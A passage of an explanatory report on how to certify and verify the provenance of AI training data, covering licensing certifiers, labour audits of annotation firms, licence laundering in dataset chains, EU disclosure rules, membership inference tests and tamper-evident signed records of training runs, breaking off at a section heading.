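The developer must also have a robust process for checking that its suppliers hold the rights they are selling, and another for recording which data went into each training run. It describes all this in a written submission, which Fairly Trained reviews. Fairly Trained may ask for more information, and it reassesses the certificate every year. Fees depend on revenue. A company earning less than $100,000 a year pays $150 to apply and $500 annually, while one earning over $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 annually.

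Many products contain several models. An image generator might use one to turn the user's request into numbers, another to produce a compressed picture from those numbers, and a third to expand the picture to full size. Each may have learned from different data, and the first often comes from another company. Fairly Trained will certify one of these models without the others. Since 2024 it has given companies with this partial certification a different badge, and its *Updating our individual model certification* requires them to tell users which parts of the product are certified and which are not. The first two recipients were Jen, for its music-generating models, and Kits AI, for its voice and instrument models.

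Like Fairtrade's mark for a single commodity, this badge lets a company get credit for the part it controls. But users have to read the explanation to see what it covers, since a certified audio model may run on instructions from an uncertified language model.

### Thirteen companies, mostly in music

In December 2025, Fairly Trained listed 13 certified companies. Eleven make music or soundscapes, including a virtual death metal band that trains on its members' own recordings. Another, Voicemod, alters voices. The last, 273 Ventures, makes KL3M, the only language model on the list. Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* places KL3M in the second batch of certifications. Weeks before that batch, Newton-Rex had told Scientific American that he knew of no large language model that could qualify.

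Fairly Trained had announced 16 certifications by August 2024, so three names are missing from the list. Jen and Kits AI may be absent because they hold the other badge. The third is Bria, an image-generator company that was among the original nine and says it trains only on licensed pictures. Bria may have let its certificate lapse, changed its product, or failed a review, but a deployer can't tell which from the list. FLOCERT's customers can lose their certificates too, but a trader who finds a name missing from a register wants to know whether the company stopped paying or was found breaking the rules.

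None of the large developers has a certificate. If the hospital from the earlier example wanted a certified chatbot, it would have one family of language models to consider.

### What the certifier takes on trust

Fairly Trained reads a company's account of its data, licences and internal procedures, but does not examine the stored datasets or watch a training run. Newton-Rex told Scientific American that the process is largely based on trust. "We don't come in and dive into your systems," he said. He thought this was adequate for the time being because companies that train without permission were quite open about it and defended the practice as fair use.

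That was a reasonable argument in early 2024. A company that tells courts and regulators it needs no licence is unlikely to apply for a certificate that requires one. But the argument gets weaker as the mark gets more valuable. If hospitals and governments began to buy only certified models, a developer that had licensed 90% of the data it needed would have a strong reason to leave the other 10% out of its submission. Fairly Trained also relies on companies to report changes made after certification, though it can withdraw a certificate without a refund if it learns of a change some other way.

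More thorough inspection would cost money that the scheme probably does not have. Thirteen companies paying the top rate would bring in $78,000 a year, and most of them are small. (Independence is a separate worry, because Fairly Trained lists a co-founder of LifeScore, one of the certified companies, on its team.) Fairly Trained could cheaply improve its checks by having both sides confirm each deal, as Fairtrade does on Fairtrace. It could ask every publisher or record label named in a submission to confirm the licence, its dates and roughly how much material it covered, although they couldn't tell the certifier what else the developer had used.

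Fairly Trained accepts a licence from a record label or stock-image library as consent, even if nobody asked the individual musician or photographer. It acknowledges that creators disagree about this, and says its first certificate is meant to separate companies that license training data from those that scrape it. The certificate doesn't cover payment or credit because, Fairly Trained argues, rights-holders who can refuse can also bargain for whatever else they want.

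But the rights-holder and the creator are often different people, and the deal may include only the rights-holder. In October 2026, the American Federation of Musicians launched a campaign for consent, credit and compensation when labels license recordings to AI companies. It was about to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records over the agreement that covers session musicians. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a sympathetic account on an artists' rights blog, describes the dispute as being about whether the owner of a recording can bargain away interests that belong to its performers. If the union is right, a model could meet all of Fairly Trained's requirements even though the musicians whose recordings it was trained on had no say.

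### How Fairwork examines labelling firms

Fairwork began in 2018 as a research project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. It rated delivery and taxi apps on how they treated workers, and later applied the method to companies that supply data work for AI. It is now a non-profit company with a certification programme. The standard has five principles:

- *Fair pay*: at least the local minimum wage, on time and in full, and beyond that a living wage.
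- *Fair conditions*: protection from the risks of the job, including distressing material, along with paid leave.
- *Fair contracts*: clear written terms, and a route to a permanent job after three years.
- *Fair management*: no harassment or discrimination, a right of appeal, and limits on surveillance.
- *Fair representation*: freedom to organise, and some say in how the company is run.

Fairwork rates companies by giving them up to two points for each principle, and a company can't get the second without the first. A missing point means that Fairwork could not find enough evidence to award it, so the company may or may not be breaking the rule.

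Fairwork (2025) assessed Appen, a large data-annotation company whose clients include Amazon and Nvidia, at a site in Cavite in the Philippines with about 1,400 data workers. Researchers visited the site, read contracts and policies, surveyed 129 workers and interviewed 14. Appen scored 4 out of 10. Workers earned about 16,200 pesos ($278) a month, which is above the legal minimum, but only 5% of those surveyed said they never worried about covering their living costs. Content moderators said they dreamed about images they had seen at work.

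Appen missed Fairwork's living-wage point after a dispute over how to define a living wage. The company argued that the figure Fairwork used, from the IBON Foundation in the Philippines, described what a whole family needs, so one worker shouldn't have to earn all of it. IBON replied that nobody can know how many earners each family has, and recommended applying the figure to each worker. Both positions are defensible, and the same wage can pass or fail depending on which one is used. Balineau and Dufeu had this sort of disagreement in mind when they called fair trade goods indeterminate.

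The other case, the Estonian firm Tinkogroup, is much smaller, with about 55 contractors who work from home, mostly in Ukraine. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) draws on 23 survey replies and interviews with eight workers. Workers earned an average of around 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, roughly twice the minimum wage but below estimates of a living wage in the cities where they live. They had no paid leave, and trainees worked for two months under a verbal agreement.

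Both companies made 15 changes while Fairwork was examining them. Appen gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave and stopped using software that monitored remote workers' screens. Tinkogroup lifted a 10% cap on annual raises and wrote a safety policy that lets people refuse disturbing work. Many of Tinkogroup's changes are new documents, and Fairwork cautions that their value depends on how the company uses them. Tinkogroup could still end its services agreement with a worker "for any reason".

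Workers volunteered for both surveys, and the employers helped circulate the invitations. Fairwork does not aim for a representative sample. This approach works well for finding problems, since a few detailed accounts of unpaid overtime are enough to start an inquiry. It provides weaker evidence that a problem is absent, particularly at a large site where frightened workers may have ignored the invitation. Still, Fairwork talks to the people concerned, whereas Fairly Trained relies on what the developer writes about them.

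### A certificate for the company that places the order

Neither Appen nor Tinkogroup received a certificate. Fairwork gives certificates to the *lead firm*, the company that commissions the work, because one-off reforms at a supplier don't last if its customers keep demanding lower prices and faster delivery. A lead firm can write labour standards into its contracts.

The process has four phases. Fairwork first maps the suppliers, reviews contracts and interviews workers. It then agrees a plan with the firm to fix the problems it found, helps the firm and its suppliers carry out the plan, and comes back to check. According to a Fairwork overview, the four phases take 6 to 12 months, with follow-up audits 12 to 24 months later. Fairwork's newer description, *Certification for the human labour behind AI*, splits the work into nine stages. By its estimates, the stages up to an agreed plan take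 23 to 40 weeks if done one after another.

Fairwork's certification has two levels. *Fairwork Onboard* lasts 12 months and means that Fairwork has examined the work, the firm has accepted the findings, and a binding plan with deadlines is in place. *Fairwork Endorsed* means that the firm has carried out the plan and Fairwork has verified the results. It remains valid as long as progress continues. A firm could therefore display the Onboard badge while its suppliers still paid less than a living wage, provided it had committed to addressing the problem. Fairtrade also lets farmers meet some requirements over several years, but a shopper who saw "certified" on a packet would probably not guess that it could mean having a plan to meet requirements rather than having met them.

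Fairwork's pages give conflicting rules for who gets Onboard, its lower badge. *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* says companies that buy only the audit receive it, while *Certification Pathways* reserves badges for companies that commit to the full process. This matters to a buyer because an audit-only company has learned what is wrong but may not have committed to a follow-up check.

A Fairwork certificate normally covers one project or contract, and the mark must show its level, scope and expiry date. Data annotation, content moderation and transcription are in scope, but model development and computing infrastructure usually are not. Fairwork will not certify a firm that blocks access to suppliers or workers, or that proposes a project too narrow to assess credibly.

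Fairwork's certification site lists no certified firms. Its case studies cover Sama and Humans in the Loop, two annotation companies that Fairwork assessed as suppliers. The endorsements come from a German ministry, McDonald's Germany and a London delivery company, and all concern Fairwork's earlier work on delivery and gig platforms.

Legislation may increase demand for certification. In November 2026 the UK government announced plans to make companies with a turnover above £350 million look for and deal with labour abuses in their supply chains. In *The legislation surrounding AI supply chains just got tighter*, Fairwork's founder, Graham (2026), advises companies to get third-party certification as evidence that they comply. He has an obvious interest in recommending this, but a large bank that buys AI would have few other ways to show that it had looked for abuses.

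Certifying individual projects is not enough for a traceability mark. Suppose a developer holds an Endorsed certificate for a contract under which 400 people in Nairobi rated chatbot answers. The certificate covers how those people were treated, but not which models were trained on their ratings or what share of all the ratings came from them. The developer would have to record that itself, and someone would have to check the record.

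### How a dataset loses its licence

Fairly Trained accepts data under "an open license appropriate to the use-case", but a developer acting in good faith can still be wrong about a dataset's licence. Most open datasets reach developers through Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. The person who uploads a dataset picks its licence from a menu and doesn't have to prove that the choice is right.

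A wrong licence label can spread because each person checks only the step before theirs, where the label seems fine. Suppose somebody collects copyrighted books and uploads them as one archive under a permissive licence, which lets anyone reuse a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Somebody else merges the archive with twenty others and gives the collection its own licence. A developer trains on the collection and releases the model under a third licence, and a company then builds an app on the model.

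This happened with Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library called Bibliotik, which circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how developers trained models on it, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA, and released them under their own terms. A Danish rights organisation forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, long after the models had been trained. In a later American lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Under that ruling, the legal risk depended on how the company got the books, which a repackaged dataset hides.

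In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, carried out the first large audit of such labels by tracing more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. They found that over 70% of the datasets had no licence listed on popular hosting sites, and that over half of the listed licences were wrong, often more permissive than the creator intended.

Newer audits follow the licence further along the supply chain, and the results don't look much better. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined permissively labelled datasets and models that feed into applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software. A permissive licence takes effect through its text, which must accompany the work. They found that 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked this text. Only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models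 had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Programmers evidently know how to include both, but most people who upload datasets either don't know how or don't bother.

The July audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, covered 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Without a licence, the creator keeps all rights, yet 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite licence. Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering".

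One of their examples is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can search by meaning. It is labelled Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, and 1,656 applications use it. The model's page lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no licence, and three have *share-alike* terms, which require anything derived from the data to carry the same terms.

Licence conditions also disappear in chains where every link has a licence. When a dataset had a permissive licence, the final application also had one 95.1% of the time. Share-alike terms lasted to the final application in 4.7% of cases, and no other kind of licence with real conditions reached 7%. Wukong100m is a dataset whose creators forbade commercial use, but none of the 89 models built on it repeats the restriction.

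The audit compares labels, and a lost label doesn't always mean a broken obligation. Lawyers disagree about whether a model counts as a derivative of its training data. If it doesn't, a share-alike licence on the data may not bind the model. The audit could also include only models whose makers declare their training data in a form software can read. These make up 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, and the audit's method can't trace the rest.

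A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model was given a licence although its data had none. They include ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and The Pile, a large collection of text. A certifier could therefore investigate a few dozen popular datasets properly, publish the findings, and require every applicant to use them instead of the label on the website. This would be much cheaper than asking each developer to repeat the research.

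### Adobe Firefly

Genuine licences can also have awkward results. Adobe launched Firefly, an image generator, in 2023 and advertised it as safe for commercial use because it was trained on Adobe Stock, the company's own picture library, and on openly licensed and public-domain images. Adobe contrasted this with rivals such as Midjourney, which had trained on pictures from across the web.

In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney. Contributors had made them with other companies' tools and uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which accepted AI images if contributors labelled them. Adobe's terms let it train on the Stock library. Adobe replied that these images were a small part of the total, and that its moderators check every submission for trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names. It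 continued to describe Firefly as commercially safe.

Whether Adobe's claim was false depends on what "licensed" means. The contributors had agreed, but the photographers whose work had trained Midjourney had not, and a little of what Midjourney learned from them presumably passed into Firefly. Under Fairly Trained's rule on synthetic data, a model that learned from Midjourney's pictures would fail unless Midjourney also qualified. With a controlled-blending mark, Adobe could have made the weaker but accurate claim that at least 95% of the images were not AI-generated.

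The rule is hard to enforce. Adobe could count its AI images because contributors had labelled them, but a contributor could have passed off a generated picture as a photograph by leaving the label off. Any developer that licenses recent text or images from a library has the same problem. The certifier might accept material from before 2022, when image generators were rare, with little checking, and check anything newer more closely.

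In December 2025 the author Elizabeth Lyon sued Adobe over a different model, the small language model SlimLM. She alleged that its training data, the open dataset SlimPajama, was derived from a collection that contained Books3.

### The summary that EU law requires

Certification is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. A company that puts a *general-purpose* model on the EU market, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, has to publish a summary of the content it trained on. The European Commission issued the template in July 2025. It asks for:

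- the approximate amount of data, in very broad bands (for text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens)
- the names of the large public datasets used
- whether the developer licensed data from rights-holders, and of what type, without having to name them
- for data from the web, the names of the crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken
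- whether the developer used customers' data
- whether it used synthetic data, and which models on the market produced it.

Smaller companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers also describe how they respected requests not to train on particular content and how they removed illegal material.

A novelist could learn from the summary that a developer used Books3, if Books3 was one of the larger public datasets. She couldn't find out whether her own book was in a licensed archive, and if she had put a chapter on her personal website, the site would almost certainly be too small to be listed. The Act's preamble says the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets.

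The summary's entries on datasets and synthetic data are probably the most useful to a deployer. A hospital can look up the history of a named dataset, and if another company's model is listed as a source of synthetic data, it can ask that company about the model. The summary helps less when a small firm has built the system on somebody else's model. If the firm has done enough further training to count as the provider of a new model, it only has to describe the data it added, so the hospital has to find the original developer's summary and read the two together.

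The duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Models released before then may lawfully have no summary until 2 August 2027. The Commission's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require the Commission to check the data work by work for copyright compliance. The Commission can object if a summary is missing or plainly inadequate, but a false one could go unnoticed for a long time.

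### Testing a model for a particular text

If developers' statements can be wrong, a certifier would want to test the model itself to work out whether a given item was in its training data. Researchers call this *membership inference*.

The usual approach relies on the fact that a model trained to predict the next word should predict a passage from its training data slightly better than a similar passage it never saw. The tester measures the model's prediction error on the passage and classifies the passage as training data if the error falls below some threshold.

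In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran several tests of whether a given text was in a model's training data. They used models whose training data was public, so they could check the results. For most kinds of text, the tests did barely better than chance. Most passages appear only once or a few times among the trillions of words used to train a large model, and a single appearance changes the model little. Many passages also exist in near-copies, so it isn't always clear which texts count as absent from the training data. Some earlier tests had seemed to work because the researchers took the absent texts from a later date, and the tests picked up on the difference in dates.

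If a model can continue a passage word for word from its opening, that is stronger evidence that the passage was in its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel and of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A model could not reproduce that much text by chance. But the test doesn't show which copy the model learned from, and fragments of books that famous appear all over the web. The study also found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books it tested, so a model's failure to recite a book is no evidence that the developer left it out.

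*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues that a positive result can't be trusted without knowing how often the test would give one for a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring that rate would require an otherwise identical model trained without the text, which nobody has. The paper proposes a way around this problem, but it requires the data's owner to prepare in advance.

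To test whether a model was trained on its archive, a publisher could write 1,000 random sentences of the same form, hide one of them in the archive, chosen at random, and keep the other 999 secret. Researchers call the hidden sentence a *canary*. The publisher then measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the model was not trained on the archive, the canary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. If the publisher does this with two separate sets and the canary ranks first in both, the chance of a coincidence is one in a million.

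A certifier could ask certified publishers to plant canaries, then check whether an archive the developer paid for went into the model, which matters under controlled blending. Publishers that refuse to license their work could also plant canaries to catch developers that use it anyway. But a canary has to appear in the training data often enough for the model to memorize it, and a developer that removes odd or repeated text may delete it by accident. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which many online services don't reveal, though a certifier could require access to them as a condition of the mark.

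All these tests check for one text at a time. They can expose a developer that falsely denied using an archive, but they can't show that a developer trained *only* on licensed data, because that would require testing for every unlicensed text. To support such a claim, the developer would need a complete record of the data that it could not secretly edit afterwards, and proof that the run used that data and no other.

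## Recording a training run so that the record cannot be altered later

Buyer and seller both confirm each Fairtrade cocoa delivery, so neither can quietly change the recorded volume a year later. A training run has no seller to confirm the data, because the developer feeds its own files into computers it owns or rents. If the developer keeps the only record, it can rewrite that record when a publisher sues. Hashes and public logs can make such rewriting visible.

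### Five steps

A developer that wants a record it can't revise would work in this order:

1. Before training, it computes hashes of the dataset, the training code and the settings (the size of the model, the number of passes over the data and so on).
2. It publishes these hashes in an *append-only log*, a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can edit without others noticing.
3. It runs the training.
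4. It computes the hash of the resulting weights.
5. It signs and publishes a statement that a run with these inputs produced these weights.

One hash is enough for a settings file, but a dataset may hold billions of documents. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a structure suited to datasets of that size, the *Merkle tree*. A program hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the *root*, remains. Changing a comma in one document changes the root. The tree also lets a developer show that a particular document is in the dataset without handing over the rest. With three billion documents, a checker needs only that document and 32 hashes to recompute the root.

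Public logs use Merkle trees too. Each new entry changes the log's root, and an outsider who saved an old root can check that the operator has only added entries since. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Engineers responded by creating public logs of all such certificates. The logs don't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, but they let a website's owner find it. A log of training runs would likewise expose misconduct, not prevent it.

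Hashing takes little time. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the files of Mistral-7B, a small language model, in 1.45 seconds, and those of the much larger Llama 3.1 405B in 32 minutes. A one-terabyte file took 13 minutes to hash. Gan and Ghodsi used the graphics chips that do the training to hash datasets up to 180 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Speed matters because someone could alter a file after the developer hashes it but before the training run reads it, and a fast enough check can run as the chips load the data.

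Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, recommend logging the dataset's hash before training begins, so that nobody can revise the data's history afterwards. Their own prototype starts only once the model is finished. Publishing the hash early commits the developer to one account before it knows who will ask questions, but it doesn't show that the training came later. A developer could train the model first, log the dataset, wait two weeks to make the timing plausible, and then log the weights.

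### Tools from the software industry

Software companies have a similar problem. A computer *builds* the program a customer installs from source code that people wrote and reviewed, and an intruder can interfere during the build. Three tools for recording builds also suit training runs.

*in-toto* is a framework that records each step of a process in a signed list of the files that went in and came out, with their hashes. A checker can then confirm that the output of one step, such as cleaning the data, is the input of the next, such as training. If someone swaps a file in between, the hashes don't match.

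*Sigstore* lets a developer sign the record without guarding a private key for years. With ordinary signing, a thief who steals that key can sign anything in the developer's name. Instead, the developer logs in to Sigstore through an account at a company such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The developer uses the key to sign the record, sends the signature to Sigstore's public log and never needs the key again. The signature is only as trustworthy as the account, so a certifier has to know which accounts belong to the developer.

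*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard a record is to forge. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

- *Level 0*: there is no record.
- *Level 1*: a record exists, but it may be unsigned, and forging it is trivial.
- *Level 2*: a hosted platform, rather than the producer's own machine, generates and signs the record. Forging it takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one.
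- *Level 3*: the platform also keeps users' jobs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of any step the user controls. Forging the record takes a flaw that most attackers couldn't exploit.

Many tools for logging training runs would reach only level 1. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes one of them, yProv4ML, which is designed to help researchers reproduce and compare their experiments. The developer adds it to its own program and chooses what to log. This works well for researchers who want a record of their own work, but it gives outsiders little protection against a dishonest developer.

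Level 3 also protects developers from their own staff. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with its model training. If the intern could also have edited the record, the company might have unknowingly signed a false one.

### Bills of materials

An *AI bill of materials* puts the main facts from a training record in a form that software can search. A deployer with two hundred AI systems can't read every training record, but if a dataset turns out to contain illegal images, as LAION-5B did, it can look up which of its systems used that dataset. The idea extends the software bill of materials, a list of the packages inside a program.

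The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began with ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) report in *AIBoMGen* that few organisations use either one for AI, partly because people have to write and update the lists by hand and partly because the formats are sometimes incompatible.

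Governments have begun to say what such a list should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI, to supplement those for software in general. The guidance is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

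A bill of materials is like the ingredients list on a packet. Anyone can write one, and using a standard format doesn't make it accurate.

### A gate for models without papers

A record is of little use if nobody checks it before running the model. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a company checkpoint called a promotion gate. A model, dataset or software package would have to pass it before anyone in the company could train with it, fine-tune it or deploy it.

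The producer would supply six claims about the training:

- the datasets, with their versions, hashes and rules for sampling from them
- the training code and its configuration
- the software environment, including the versions of important libraries
- a summary of the settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the weights) and the random seed
- the type of chip and the versions of its supporting software
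- the start and end times, a hash of the training log and the hashes of the output files.

The producer would write these claims as in-toto statements, sign them through Sigstore and tie them to the model's hash, so that nobody could attach them to a different model. A CycloneDX file would hold six further claims about the release, including its file format, whether it contains executable code, its security scan results and the permissions it needs.

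The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that lets hidden code run when someone opens it. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so a person can ask the producer for a signature or a safer format. If the company also opens the file in an isolated test environment and the file tries to contact an unknown server, the gate blocks the model.

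A model whose only fault is missing documentation is therefore quarantined, not rejected. This is sensible for a security team in 2026, because so few models have signed training records that a stricter rule would block nearly all of them. A deployer that buys only models carrying the mark could set a stricter rule.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper, and Tan and colleagues have not yet measured anything. They plan to test the gate on compromised software packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with hidden backdoors, and to record how long each check takes and how often the gate stops harmless files. The rate of false alarms may matter most, because staff who see them every day will start approving models without investigating.

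### A platform that writes the record itself

In Tan and colleagues' scheme, the producer makes the claims, whereas in AIBoMGen, a prototype by Vandendriessche and colleagues at Ghent University, the platform that runs the training makes them.

A developer uploads its dataset, an untrained or partly trained model and the settings, but can't log in to the platform's machine or run its own program there. The platform copies the files into an isolated container, trains the model with a program its operators have approved, and records the software environment. It hashes the inputs and outputs, lists them in an in-toto record, writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX format, and signs both documents. Anyone with the platform's public key can then check the signatures or submit a file to see whether its hash matches the record.

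The Ghent team tested this on one computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor and an Nvidia RTX 3060, a graphics card made for gamers. They varied the number of *epochs*, or passes over the data:

| Epochs | Training time | Time to produce the record | Record's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s | 2.9% |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.7% |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.2% |

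The time spent hashing hardly changes as training gets longer, because the platform hashes the same files however often the run reads them. A large language model has far more data to hash, but this should still take little time compared with weeks of training. The platform detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file it had recorded.

The restriction on code is a bigger obstacle. AIBoMGen can only train models that sort items into categories or predict numbers, from tables or images, using Google's TensorFlow software, so it can't train a chatbot. Large developers write their own training programs and treat them as trade secrets, so they are unlikely to use somebody else's fixed program. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept the restriction because a user who could run arbitrary code could falsify the record. They suggest that secure hardware might later allow more freedom.

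The platform also does not evaluate the data it records. If a developer uploads pirated novels in a valid format, AIBoMGen will hash them, train on them and sign an accurate record. A certifier would still have to find out where the files came from.

### The record for an invented model

Suppose a company called Larch Labs trains Larch-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights). Larch follows the five steps, signs the record itself and gives the certifier its stored files. The certifier can check some of the record without trusting Larch:

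| Field | Entry | What the certifier can confirm alone | What rests on Larch's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Larch Labs | The signature comes from Larch's registered account | Nothing |
| Dataset | Root hash of 3 billion documents, logged on 2 March 2026 | The stored documents give this root, and the log entry has this date | The run read these documents and no others |
| Sources | 212 archives, each with a licence number | Every document has an archive and a licence number beside it | The documents really came from those archives under those licences |
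| Code and software | Hashes of the training program and its libraries | The stored copies match | This program ran, without changes |
| Settings | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens, one epoch, a random seed | The settings file matches its logged hash, and the model has 7 billion parameters | The run used the other settings |
| Starting point | Random weights, no base model | Nothing | All of it |
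| Computers | 256 chips in a Finnish data centre | Nothing | All of it |
| Dates | 3 to 12 March 2026 | Larch logged the dataset before these dates and the weights after them | The training took place in between |
| Training log | Hash of a file of error measurements | The stored file matches | The measurements are real |
| Output | Hash of a 14-gigabyte file of weights | The file matches | This run produced it |

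The certifier could check some of the items in the last column with others instead of relying on Larch. Publishers could confirm the licences, and the data centre could confirm that it rented Larch 256 chips in March.

The certifier can also check whether the numbers are consistent, as FLOCERT's auditors do when they compare a depot's cocoa with the area its farmers cultivate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. Larch-7B would need 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion operations, or 8.4 × 10^22. If each of the 256 chips performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes about nine and a half days, which agrees with the dates.

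This would expose a clumsy invention, such as a claim that the same run used 32 chips, but not a modest omission. If Larch had also trained on 100 billion tokens of pirated books and left them out of the record, the run would have lasted about 11 hours longer, and a slightly lower estimate of the chips' speed would explain the difference.

On its own, the certifier can confirm only facts about files, accounts and publication dates. It has to take Larch's word for every claim about the run itself. To narrow this gap, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a signed entry for every update to the weights, which made training at most 19% slower on a 2-billion-parameter model.

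### Whose signature it is

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that a statement about how a model was made should include the process, the inputs and the identity of whoever vouches for them. The identity matters most, because a signature and a public log can show who made the statement and when, but not whether it is true.

The coalition answers that buyers who catch a signer lying can stop trusting its other statements. The signed record is also useful evidence of the lie. If Larch left the pirated books out of its record and a court later obtained its training files, Larch couldn't claim that it had always disclosed the books or that somebody had mislaid the list. This might deter a company with a reputation to protect, if there is a fair chance that someone will eventually see the files.

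The record is worth more than a self-declaration only if the signing key belongs to someone who observed the run and whom the developer can't instruct. A developer that rents its computers could have the cloud provider sign, as at SLSA's upper levels. The provider would know which customer ran the job, when, and on how many chips, but it would know less about the data unless its own software hashed it. Cloud providers also aren't always neutral. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic, which trains on their computers.

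A developer with its own data centre has no outside platform to sign its training records. The certifier could install recording software there and keep the signing key, but the developer's engineers would control the machines the software runs on. They could give the software one dataset to record and train the model on another, unless the hardware itself could verify what was running. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a platform like theirs. That would resolve doubts about the platform's neutrality but would not persuade large developers to use it.

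AIBoMGen currently signs everything with a single key that the platform holds. Anyone who stole that key could forge a record for any model, so Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend storing the key in tamper-resistant hardware and replacing it regularly. They also suggest that a later version could give each organisation its own signing key. That would limit the damage from a theft, but a developer could then sign a record of a run that never took place on the platform. A scheme that adopted this idea should therefore require the platform's signature as well.

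### Public hashes and secret data

Developers will not publish their datasets, and even a list of hashes can reveal much of what a dataset contains. A rival could hash every well-known dataset and every book it owns, then look for matches. Publishing only the root of the hash tree reveals less, but to prove that one document is in the tree, the developer must reveal some neighbouring hashes, which the checker could try to match in the same way.

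Developers can stop a rival from identifying a document in the record by hashing their own copy. They do this by adding a *salt*, a secret random number, to each document before hashing it. A rival who has the same book but doesn't know the salt gets a different hash. Salting matters most for short entries. For example, Tan and colleagues would record the chip type and software versions as a hash, but there are so few likely combinations that, without a salt, an outsider could hash them all and see which one matched.

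Meiklejohn and colleagues combine salts with a way to prove that a document is absent. The developer uses a secret key to compute each document's position in the tree. Nobody else can work out the position, but anyone can check that the developer computed it correctly. If a novelist asks whether her book is in the tree, the developer shows her the entry at the book's position or proves that the position is empty, and she learns nothing about the other documents. In a test with 100 million entries, building the tree took 96 seconds and each proof took a small fraction of a second.

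After the discovery in LAION-5B, a certifier could have used this method to ask every developer about each reported image. But it finds only exact copies. If a developer had shrunk an image before hashing it, the original's position would be empty even though the model had learned from the picture. To search for near-copies, a certifier has to see the data. The developer could show it the full dataset in confidence and publish only the root, and the certifier could use the root to check that these were the files the developer had committed to.

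As Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, all these proofs concern the list the developer committed to, which may differ from the data it trained on. A developer that trained on Books3 but left it off the list could still produce a valid proof that any given book in Books3 was not on the list.

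## Checking that the recorded run produced the model

An auditor working for the certifier could check whether Larch trained only on the documents in its signed record by trying to repeat the run. The auditor would train on the listed documents with the recorded settings, then compare a hash of the resulting weights with a hash of Larch's. If Larch had secretly added Books3, the weights would differ, and so would the hashes.

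The hashes would almost certainly differ even if Larch had been honest, because training doesn't normally repeat exactly. A full repeat would also cost about as much as the original. An auditor can avoid these problems by repeating only part of the run, by requiring the developer to train in a way that repeats exactly, or by asking for a mathematical proof.

### Why the same run gives different weights

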